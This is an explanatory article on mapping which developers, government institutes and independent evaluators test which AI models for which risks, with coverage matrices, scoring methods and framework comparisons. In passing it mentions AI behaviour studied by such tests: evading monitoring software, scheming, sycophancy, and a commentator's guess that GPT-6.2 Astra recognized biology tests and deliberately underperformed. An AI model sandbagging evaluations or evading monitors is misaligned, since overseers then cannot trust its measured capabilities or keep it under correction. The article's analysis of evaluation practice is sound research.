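# Mapping Which Organizations Test Which AI Risks

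## What is a map of AI risk testing, and who does the testing?

A map of AI risk testing is a record of which organizations have tested which AI models for which kinds of harm. No official body keeps one. The companies that build the models test them, as do government institutes, specialist firms, nonprofits and universities, and the results are scattered across company documents, agency websites and research papers. Several research groups have used these sources to compile partial maps. These are usually coverage matrices, tables that record, for each organization, risk and model, whether anyone reported a test and in what detail.

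Such a map should be able to tell a reader who has tested a newly released model for its ability to help with a cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra makes a good test case. It came out in mid-November 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of what AI can do. By early December at least three organizations had reported cyber tests of it:

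| Tester | Kind of organization | Reported cyber result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The developer | The model meets "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's own risk scale |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Government institute | The model broke into a simulated company network in 12 of 12 attempts |
| Irregular | Private security firm | No improvement over the previous model, GPT-6 Astra |

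The first and last rows come from *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. The middle row comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, a Diario TI news report on the institute's test.

Three organizations contributed to the test in the middle row. UK AISI built the network, called Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the score shows what the model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do. The model also worked alone, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI did not measure how much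 the model could help a human attacker. Because the question was about help, AISI's test doesn't strictly answer it.

### Terms and risk domains

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Zero Energy tests what a model can do. Other evaluations test what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users without being asked to, or what it can be made to do, such as whether people can trick it past its safeguards.

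A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI calls its card for the earlier GPT-5.6 models "a detailed report" of its work on their safety risks before deployment. A frontier safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which severe risks it will assess and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of capability. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and planned to limit the model's most advanced cyber functions at first to a group of testers.

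A risk domain is a class of possible harm for which organizations test models. Six come up throughout the maps:

- CBRN evaluations ask whether a model gives someone real help toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Cyber evaluations measure whether a model can find software flaws, write code that exploits them, or carry an attack through a whole network.
- Loss-of-control evaluations look for signs that a system might act outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or correct, for instance by evading the software that monitors it.
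- Evaluations of automated AI research, which OpenAI calls "AI Self-Improvement", test how much of the work of building better AI a model can do itself.
- Manipulation evaluations measure how far a model can shift what people believe or do.
- Evaluations of social harms cover damage from everyday use, such as biased treatment and loss of privacy.

People disagree about whether the last domain belongs on the same map as the others. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), for example, excludes bias and privacy from its scope.

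### The four groups of testers

Developers have the most access to their models, including the weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data, and versions from before and after safety training. Some tests depend on material that no outsider holds. In one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi describes it, the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI research experiments and has to find the cause. Developers usually publish their results in the system card and choose what it includes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what is released, because they hold the data, logs and model access that testing needs.

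Government institutes test advanced models. UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and describes itself on its website as the first state-backed organization devoted to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If a developer cooperates, an institute can get access to a model before its public release and with its safeguards off, as UK AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Institutes can also draw on expertise inside government, which matters in classified areas where a developer may lack the data. They publish technical reports and blog posts, and some of their findings appear in system cards.

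Institutes sometimes test together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports one assessment by two institutes, which a careless mapmaker would count as two. Larger joint exercises are even harder to record because institutes take different roles. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues coded the role of all ten member institutes in three joint tests by an international network. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the researchers found no documentation that it ran a model. Singapore and the UK led the testing, so marking all three countries simply as participants would hide the difference in their roles.

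Independent evaluators are non-government organizations that test other organizations' models. Irregular works on cyber risks and SecureBio on biological risks. METR is known for tests of autonomous AI research, and Apollo Research for tests of scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. Their access depends on what the developer agrees to share. According to a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, an evaluator rerunning a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. An evaluator using its own methods may need only a representative version and existing documentation, though a version with limited safety training can help. Some evaluators publish their own reports. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, compared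 with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other evaluators' work is described only in a passage of the developer's system card.

Academics and civil society groups mostly work from outside, with models that are already public. They send queries and study the answers, or they examine the weights where a developer has released them. They publish papers and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Query access isn't enough for many rigorous audits, and Adan and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. For some harms, working from outside is only a small disadvantage. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), an early attempt to divide the work, gives developers the main responsibility for testing their own systems, but it also finds that third parties are often better placed to study effects on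 society, which can't be determined by inspecting a model's internals.

### Why nobody holds the whole picture

Most risk management by AI companies remains voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues note, and existing rules often leave developers to assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice and fall into both groups. Those who test a model are therefore seldom required to report the testing to a central body.

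Confidentiality also limits what a map can show. The Frontier Model Forum expects outside assessors to keep confidentiality agreements because they may handle company secrets or dangerous findings, so an evaluator may not be free to describe what it tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that system cards differ widely in how they describe outside involvement and often omit the methods. Companies also frequently update their systems without giving third parties access to reassess them, so an entry on a map can refer to a version that people no longer use.

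The results that are published are hard to compare. For GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability, OpenAI assigned a threshold level, AISI recorded 11 successes in 11 completed runs, and Irregular recorded 86 challenges solved out of 226. There is no way to convert one of these measures into another. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) surveyed the research literature and found that separate communities use the same key terms in different senses, so anyone compiling a map has to decide whether two reports are about the same risk.

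### Repeated tests and missing tests

Duplication means that two or more organizations test the same model for the same risk. Replication is duplication that adds information because it independently checks an earlier result.

The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are an example of replication. OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. thezvi guesses that the model recognized some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, a possibility that readers would have had no reason to consider if they had seen only OpenAI's figures.

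Repeating a test adds less when the testers share material. AISI developed its advanced cyber tasks with Irregular and Crystal Peak Security, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If AISI and Irregular ran overlapping tasks on one model, the map would show two tests. The second run might catch an error in the first team's setup, but it would be much weaker evidence that the tasks measure the right thing.

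Blank cells need similar care. A reporting gap is a risk domain for which nobody has published a test of a model, and a testing gap is one for which nobody has carried out a test, published or not. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its report on 1 December. Anyone who looked for that report in between would have found nothing, and would have been wrong to infer that AISI had not run the test. (OpenAI's system card already covered cyber, so the domain as a whole was not blank. Had AISI been the only tester, it would have been.)

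Testing gaps are harder to demonstrate, because doing so requires knowing what was tested in private. The record shows that AISI did not test for help to human attackers, which is partial evidence of a gap. It would be a testing gap within the cyber domain only if OpenAI, Irregular and everyone else had not tested for it either.

### A proposal for dividing the work

Maps describe who does test what. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took up how the work might be divided. Their subject is the development of evaluations, meaning the creation of the tests, though they concede that the line between creating, running and interpreting a test can blur. They compare four approaches:

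| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government institute | Independence, information security, access to classified material | Expensive, and does little to build up outside evaluators |
| An institute with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified material | Expensive, with coordination costs |
| Third parties, with funding from institutes or AI companies | Replication, room for experiment, growth of the field | Weaker quality control and less public accountability |
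| AI companies | Expertise and low cost | Conflict of interest, weaker oversight |

The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among these, although its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: what expertise it calls for, how sensitive the information is, how urgently a test is needed, and whether the test's developer has good incentives to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily a public body could verify that the test works.

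For this sorting, decision-makers first ask who is capable of developing a given evaluation, and then which of those candidates are suitable, judging by their speed and independence. If the best-equipped candidate has a conflict of interest, the decision depends on whether a public body could detect a bad test.

Two of the memo's examples both concern biological weapons, but the memo assigns them to different testers. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, with deep access to the model, could require classified information, so the memo assigns it to government institutes. It assigns a study that uses unclassified information to examine whether a model helps people with biological weapons to several funded third parties, possibly alongside a legal duty on AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. A map would therefore need more than a single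 column for biology to show whether anyone had followed the memo's advice.

For cyber misuse tests that need no special access, Thurnherr and colleagues again favor funded third parties. AISI used a contractor for Zero Energy, but AISI also had access to a model with its safeguards off, so the two cases are not quite comparable. People from Apollo Research, SecureBio and UK AISI co-wrote the memo, and these organizations stand to gain work under such a scheme. The memo acknowledges that its criteria rest on questions researchers have not studied enough, such as the relative scale of different AI risks, and that the right answer will differ between countries. It also suggests that governments could require companies to report the evaluations they develop or run, partly so that public bodies can see which evaluations nobody is working on.

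## How is such a map made?

Anyone mapping AI risk testing has to work from published documents until governments make companies report the evaluations they run, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest. The mapmaker picks a set of models and a period, collects documents about those models, and chooses a list of risk domains. Someone then scores each document for each domain, a second person scores part of the same material as a check, and the mapmaker adds up the results.

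Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) followed these steps in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* to find out who reports tests for bias, privacy and other social effects of AI. They describe their method in enough detail to show how much each choice can change the map.

The result is a coverage matrix. Each entry, c(o,d,m), is a score for how fully organization o has reported a test of model m in domain d. For a single model, the matrix is a table with a row for each organization and a column for each domain. A map of fifty models has fifty such tables.

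### Models, dates and documents

There is no register of AI models to sample from, so Reuel and colleagues compiled their own list from existing sources. They took candidates from the Foundation Model Transparency Index (which scores developers on what they disclose), SaferAI's record of model releases, an overview of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the LMArena leaderboard, and a report by Concordia AI on AI safety work in China. They added developers who appeared in other leaderboards and technical reports. From this list they took every official release, including versions that the developer had trained further for a purpose such as chat, which gave them 186 reports that developers had published at release.

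A sample drawn from rankings and indexes is biased toward famous models. The researchers concede that this may partly explain why obscure models look so neglected in their data.

The mapmaker also has to decide what counts as one model. Suppose a map has four domains, and one developer releases a single model and reports tests in all four. Another releases a model in three sizes, with one shared report that covers one domain. If each size counts separately, 7 of the map's 16 model-domain pairs have a test (44%). If the three sizes count as one model, 5 of 8 pairs do (63%). Reuel and colleagues gave different sizes and variants their own rows, which is more precise but gives large model families more weight in any total.

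Dates matter because reports come out after tests, as AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra did, and academic papers take even longer. Reuel and colleagues ran their searches from July to October 2025 and kept only peer-reviewed papers. This excludes some weak work, but it also makes the newest models look less tested than they are.

The researchers searched developers' websites by hand for technical reports, model cards, blog posts and press releases. To find documents from outside testers, they entered phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" plus a keyword into Paperfinder, a search tool for research papers, and used similar queries to find leaderboards. This second stage covered everything published after a model's release and produced 248 more sources.

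A developer's release report enters the data whether or not it mentions bias, while an outside paper enters because someone searched for papers on bias and found it. If developers score lower than outsiders on average, the search may account for some of the gap. It would be fairer to check, for each model, whether any outsider had tested it in each domain, and to count the cases where none had.

Testers keep some tests confidential, and *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that this is often legitimate. They have far more reason to withhold the details of a bioweapons evaluation than those of a bias benchmark, so a map built from public documents will probably understate testing most in the domains with the most dangerous information.

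### The list of risk domains

Researchers don't agree on a standard list of social impacts, let alone of AI risks in general. Reuel and colleagues passed over some existing lists because they were too detailed to apply, others because they treated social impact as a single item, and others because they covered only how a model behaves. They settled on seven categories from a 2023 taxonomy by Irene Solaiman, who is also one of the paper's authors, and others:

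- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- disparate performance
- environmental costs and carbon emissions
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Similar categories on such a list need a clear boundary. "Bias" means a model makes prejudiced associations, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman. "Disparate performance" means it works less well for some groups, such as giving worse answers in one dialect than in another. A paper titled "Bias in Language Models" could belong under either, so the coder (the person who scores it) has to read the methods to find out which.

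The taxonomy also separates properties of the model from effects that depend on how people use it, such as inequality or loss of trust. Reuel and colleagues mapped only the model properties. A high score for bias on their map therefore means that someone has measured skewed associations in a model's data or output, not that anyone has checked whether an employer who used the model turned down more women.

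The choice of domains can remove whole organizations from a map. The researchers reviewed reports from UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because they covered subjects such as biosecurity. Someone who saw only the finished data might conclude that these organizations test very little.

### Scoring the documents

Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 in each of the seven categories:

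| Score | What the coder finds | For example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No report of an evaluation | Nothing on the subject |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check for X" |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | A percentage on a named benchmark |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result and put it in context | The same percentage, with the prompts, settings and scoring rules |

They adjusted the rules for environmental and financial costs, where there is no benchmark to run and a developer instead reports things like hardware and energy use.

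The scale measures how fully someone has reported a test. The researchers did not judge the tests' quality because, they argue, nobody can do so until developers disclose more. So a poorly designed bias benchmark with a thorough write-up earns a 3, while a careful government test of bioweapons knowledge earns a 1 if the public knows about it only from one sentence in a system card. In secretive domains, a low score is therefore weak evidence of poor testing.

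Choosing between a 2 and a 3 also takes judgment, since "enough detail" depends on what the coder wants to know. Coders may have loyalties too. Some of the paper's authors had contributed to models or evaluations in the sample. They disclose this and put every document through the same procedure.

Double coding catches some of these problems. One person scored each item, with spot checks by hand, and a second person independently scored 390 of the items. The coders discussed their disagreements, and a lead author made the final decision.

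A high rate of agreement can be misleading when most entries are zero, as they often are in a coverage matrix. Suppose two coders each go through 200 entries and each finds a reported test in 20 of them, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on the 5 and on 165 zeros, which is 170 out of 200, or 85%. That sounds respectable. But two people who had each picked 20 entries at random would agree on about 164. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for agreement between coders, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

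(170 − 164) ÷ (200 − 164) = 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so these two coders agree barely more often than they would by guessing. Readers can't tell this from a map that reports only the raw percentage of agreement.

Double coding also can't fix a wrong instruction in the guide. If both coders follow an instruction to accept a press release as a full report, they will agree with each other and both be too generous.

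### Coverage and tester count

Once scoring is complete, the mapmaker chooses a threshold t, the lowest score that counts as a reported test. Two measures depend on this threshold.

Coverage is the share of domain-model pairs for which at least one organization reaches the threshold:

coverage(t) = (pairs (d,m) where c(o,d,m) ≥ t for at least one o) ÷ (all pairs (d,m))

Tester count is the number of organizations that reach the threshold for one pair:

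testers(d,m,t) = number of organizations o with c(o,d,m) ≥ t

Here is an invented example with one model, four domains and three testers. The lower rows give the tester count at each threshold.

| | Biology | Cyber | Manipulation | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Government institute | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent evaluator | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testers, threshold 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
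| Testers, threshold 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Testers, threshold 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At threshold 1, three of the four domains have a tester, so coverage is 75%. At threshold 2, manipulation no longer counts because the developer mentioned it only vaguely, and coverage falls to 50%. People could therefore quote this table accurately either to praise the industry or to criticize it.

When the threshold rises to 3, coverage stays at 50%, but the number of testers falls from three to two for biology and from two to one for cyber. A map needs both measures because coverage doesn't change when a risk loses its second tester.

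The tester count shows when more than one organization has tested the same risk, but not whether they repeated the same test, because the matrix doesn't record whether the developer and the institute used the same tasks. Similarly, the zeros for privacy show only that no tests were reported. Tests may have been run without being reported.

Mapmakers often publish average scores as well, and these need more care. The developer's and the institute's four scores both average 1.5, even though the developer has published something about three domains and the institute has published full reports on two and nothing on the others. Averaging also counts a move from silence to a vague mention the same as a move from a bare result to a full account. Reuel and colleagues publish averages, but to compare types of developer they used ordinal regression, a statistical method that relies on the order of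 the scores and doesn't assume equal steps between them.

### The same tests on a different list

Suppose the first column in the example were headed "CBRN", although every test in it was biological. The scores would be the same, so coverage at threshold 1 would still be 75%. If the mapmaker then split CBRN into its four parts, the chemical, radiological and nuclear columns would contain only zeros, and coverage would fall to three out of seven, or 43%.

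The figure can also go up. If the mapmaker keeps the original biology column and merges manipulation and privacy into one column for social harms, the developer's vague mention of manipulation counts as covering both. All three domains then have a tester, so coverage is 100%, even though nobody has run or canceled a test.

The CBRN case is a practical worry because developers and institutes often use the four-part label. A system card could have a long CBRN chapter with detailed biological tests but nothing about radiological or nuclear weapons. A coder who worked from the headings would give it a 3.

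The right level of detail depends on the decision the map is for. An official deciding whether to fund tests for nuclear risks needs a nuclear column, but a mapmaker who splits domains far enough will find zeros almost everywhere, many of them trivial. Readers can't compare coverage figures from maps that use different lists of domains, but if mapmakers publish the individual entries, others can at least regroup them. Reuel and colleagues released their data, with scores for each category.

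Coverage also weights every column equally. In the example, a new privacy test would raise coverage by 25 percentage points and a fourth biology test would not change it, regardless of which risk is more dangerous.

### Documents are not tests

One difficulty with counting reports instead of building a matrix is that a single report can contain both first-party and third-party results. Of the 248 later sources that Reuel and colleagues collected, 211 contain only third-party results and 17 contain only developers' results on their own models. The other 20 come from developers who tested their own model alongside other companies' models. Counting those 20 in both groups gives 231 sources with third-party results and 37 with first-party results, a total of 268 from 248 documents. The researchers dealt with this by labeling each result separately.

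In the invented example, one system card from the developer could account for three of the entries above zero, one report from the institute for two, and one report from the independent evaluator for one. Three documents would then account for six entries. Several documents can also describe the same test. An institute might describe one cyber test in a technical report and a blog post, and the developer might summarize it in the system card. Someone who counted documents would count three cyber tests instead of one.

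Even if the developer ran five cyber benchmarks, c(o,d,m) is a single number, most sensibly the highest score that any of them earned. The matrix therefore shows how many organizations have reported on a domain, and how fully, but not how much testing each one did.

Even counting the organizations can be hard. The social-impact data list the source of each result and whether it came from the model's own developer. But two papers from one university laboratory count as two sources, so a mapmaker would have to look up who wrote each paper to count the testers. *Evaluation Cards*, a project that gathers benchmark results, found that leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs use incompatible formats, which makes this harder.

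### What the reports leave out

Coders can only score what a report contains, and reports often omit facts that a coder needs. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, measured how often. They first read 25 earlier papers on AI auditing and evaluation to establish what a good report should include. Then they examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, by developers and by third parties such as METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. They found large differences in how often the reports gave each kind of context:

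| Context | Reports that give it, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| The testers' expertise | 12 |
| The access and resources the testers had | 7 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 4 |
| The testers' background, such as their track record | 3 |
| How someone chose the testers, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 |
| When the findings would become obsolete | 0 |

The reports gave slightly less information than one might infer from the table. Staufer and colleagues scored each component 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. No report got a 2 for access or for integrity, which is their name for the selection, payment and independence of testers. The three reports that gave any information about integrity mostly described contracts with people who served as a human comparison group, and included little about the testers. By contrast, all 20 reports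 gave at least a general account of their procedures.

Their average for "Review" is another example of a broad category hiding a gap. It was 1.10 out of 2, among the better results, though only four reports mentioned peer review or a quality check. The category also includes contact details, summaries for non-technical readers and definitions of terms, which are much easier to supply.

Like the 0 to 3 scale, this one measures reporting. A report that said nobody had reviewed it, and explained why, would get full marks for review. The sample is also small and predates the current generation of models, so the exact counts may no longer hold. A coder could not safely fill in a missing detail from an organization's other reports, because four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

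These omissions make the matrix harder to fill in. If a system card credits a test to "external experts", the coder doesn't know which row to put it in. Two such mentions in different documents might refer to one firm or two, so the number of testers is uncertain. If nobody has stated when a result expires, the coder can't tell whether it still applies after an update.

Missing information about access is more serious because it changes what a result means. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. Suppose another tester had tried the public version and the model had refused every request. Both could earn a 3 for cyber, and the matrix would show two testers, although one had measured what the model can do and the other how well its safeguards work. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* includes the state of a model's safeguards among the facts readers need to judge a safety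 claim.

A mapmaker could withhold a 3 from any report that doesn't describe the testers' access. Under that rule, at most 7 of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues read could have received a 3. A less strict coder might give a 3 to many more of them, so two maps can differ widely at threshold 3 even if both coding teams were careful and consistent. I expect less disagreement at threshold 2, where a coder only has to find a concrete result.

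A map would be more informative if it recorded the tester's identity, access and review separately, with "not stated" as a possible value. That value would come up often. *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, on the Evaluation Cards website, shows that 78% of the benchmark results the project has collected leave out at least one detail of the setup. This is partly because few rules call for such information. Staufer and colleagues went through 21 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and only 2 required or recommended that a report describe the testers' access and resources. One person who writes evaluation reports told them that testers leave out such context because they are short of time or think the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

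## Which risks do developers promise to test, and which do they report testing?

Developers promise to test certain risks in their frontier safety frameworks and report what they tested in their system cards. Comparing the two shows whether each company tests what it said it would, and which risks no company promised to test.

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts, includes a table of the frameworks of 12 developers. The table lists the risks that each framework covers and what the developer promises to do at each level of risk. The report synthesizes existing research and does not aim to record who tests what.

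### What 12 frameworks cover

Here is the list of covered risks rearranged as a matrix. A dash means that the table names no such risk for that developer.

| Developer | Biological or CBRN | Cyber | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological or chemical | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Anthropic | CBRN | "Under assessment" | Yes | – | – | – |
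| Google | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Meta | Biological or chemical | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | – | Malware only | – | – | – | Yes |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Magic | Biological or chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Naver | Biological or chemical | – | – | Yes | – | – |
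| G42 | Biological or chemical | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| **Total** | 11 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Eleven of the 12 frameworks cover biological weapons in some form. Ten cover cyber risks, if Anthropic's "under assessment" label counts as coverage and Cohere's mention of malware does not. Only half cover automated AI research, and the same number cover loss of control. Few cover manipulation or discrimination.

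Six developers in the first column name all four parts of CBRN, while the other five name only biological or chemical threats. A separate column for nuclear weapons would have six entries instead of 11.

The loss-of-control column also combines several risks. Only xAI and Naver use the phrase "loss of control". Google's entry is about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and Magic's is about a model that copies itself and adapts without help. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" and G42's "autonomous operation" could also describe an agent that works alone but remains under a criminal's full control. Microsoft's entry also includes AI research, so the same phrase fills two of Microsoft's cells.

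Cohere's row is the hardest to code. Its framework covers "malicious use", such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harm in ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code. One coder might count only these examples, while another might fill in the first column too, reasoning that building a bioweapon is obviously malicious use. Naver raises the same problem because its framework covers "misuse" and gives biochemical weapons as its example. The total for cyber could range from 9 to 12, depending on how a coder treats Cohere, Naver and Anthropic.

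Bengio and colleagues write that frameworks focus on a subset of risks, so unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis. Their table doesn't list either as a covered risk, although Cohere's "malicious use" could include both. Neither harm requires a frontier model, which may be why documents about frontier risks leave them out. People are already using AI to make intimate images of others without consent.

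### What a developer commits to

A developer can list a risk in its framework without promising to test every model for it. Frameworks mostly consist of if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will add safeguards or hold the model back. The developer normally has to run an evaluation to find out whether the condition is met, and Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks commonly require one before the developer adds safeguards.

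Some commitments are weaker than this because they are conditional. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, promises dangerous-capability evaluations only if a model's scores on general capability benchmarks cross set thresholds. It could therefore release a model that scores below them without testing it for biological risks and still keep its promise. Treating every "yes" in the matrix as a promised test would wrongly record such a release as a broken promise.

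Frameworks also differ in how often the developer must test and how much margin it leaves between a test result and the danger level. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply, partly because there are no standardized external audits.

### Revisions since the table

The table describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July. The policy's first version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to the recommendations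 unilaterally.

The thresholds have changed too. Version 3.4 has two for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon, and the other covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A third threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where a model might sabotage the work of people relying on it. The fourth covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, though Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research.

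Anthropic's row in the matrix therefore needs a new entry under loss of control, and "CBRN" should become "Biological or chemical". The cyber entry should probably be removed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it reported cyber tests but no decision under the policy, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale technological risks. However, the policy doesn't contain all of Anthropic's commitments, because the company deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

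Meta's row also needs changing. In Bengio and colleagues' table, its framework covered cyber and biological or chemical risks, but Meta also made a decision about loss of control for its 2026 model Muse Spark. These changes raise the total for loss of control from 6 to 8 and lower the total for cyber from 10 to 9. The other rows still describe the frameworks as they stood in the February report.

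Anthropic now writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it promises to publish Risk Reports covering its models' capabilities, how they could cause harm, its safeguards and its overall judgment of the risk. The matrix doesn't show this change, although it matters more for a map than any other change to Anthropic's policy. It lets Anthropic replace tests that no longer work, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company skipped a test.

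### How the Index records tests

The Index comes closest to a ready-made matrix of the tests that companies report. Its Summer 2026 edition, published in July, uses evidence up to June 3. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, one of which covers dangerous-capability evaluations.

For this indicator, the Future of Life Institute reads the system card of one leading model from each company and fills in a table with five domains: biological and chemical risk, cyber, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. A full entry records what the company decided under its framework and why, which tests it ran, and how it ran them. For some domains, the Institute also notes whether the company changed the model after the final tests. It writes "Not Mentioned" where it finds nothing.

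So the entries are descriptions, unlike the scores from 0 to 3 that Reuel and colleagues gave. Simplified to whether a company reported a test for risk in each domain, they look like this:

| Company and model | Biological and chemical | Cyber | AI research | Scheming and misalignment | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
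| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Unclear |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | No details | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | – | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, V4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | – | – | – | – | – |
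| **Total "yes"** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Companies reported tests for 21 of the 45 pairs of company and domain, or 47%. The top five companies reported tests for 21 of their 25 pairs, or 84%, and the bottom four reported none.

The two cells marked "Unclear" show how much depends on the coder's judgment. xAI tested Grok 4.1 for dishonesty and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The Institute put these tests under scheming and wrote in the manipulation cell that the scheming section already included them. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The Institute noted the score but judged it unrelated to risk assessment, though it counted CyberGym among Anthropic's cyber tests for Opus 4.7. The difference is that Anthropic presented its score as evidence about risk, while Z.ai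 presented its score as evidence of a good product. A map of what has been measured should include both kinds of result.

If the two unclear cells and Z.ai's cell without details all count, coverage rises to 24 out of 45, or 53%.

An empty cell means only that nothing was reported. The Institute has to rely on what companies publish and can't verify it. The Institute suggests that Chinese companies may have made few voluntary commitments partly because China's regulatory system is different. Even so, China has no binding national rule on assessing frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as possible dangers of large models, but the only testing of these models it specifies in detail is whether they help with cyberattacks.

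The indicator may also omit relevant material. Elsewhere in the Index, reviewers credit Alibaba with openly disclosing its model's tendency toward misaligned behavior, yet Alibaba's cell for scheming and misalignment is empty. The disclosure may have described an incident rather than a test.

### More reporting, lower coverage

The previous edition of the Index, from winter 2025, covered eight companies and four domains. Under the same coding, the Future of Life Institute recorded that companies had reported tests for 17 of the 32 company-domain pairs, or 53%. This count includes Meta's statement that it had tested Llama 4 for help with weapons, even though the statement did not describe the tests.

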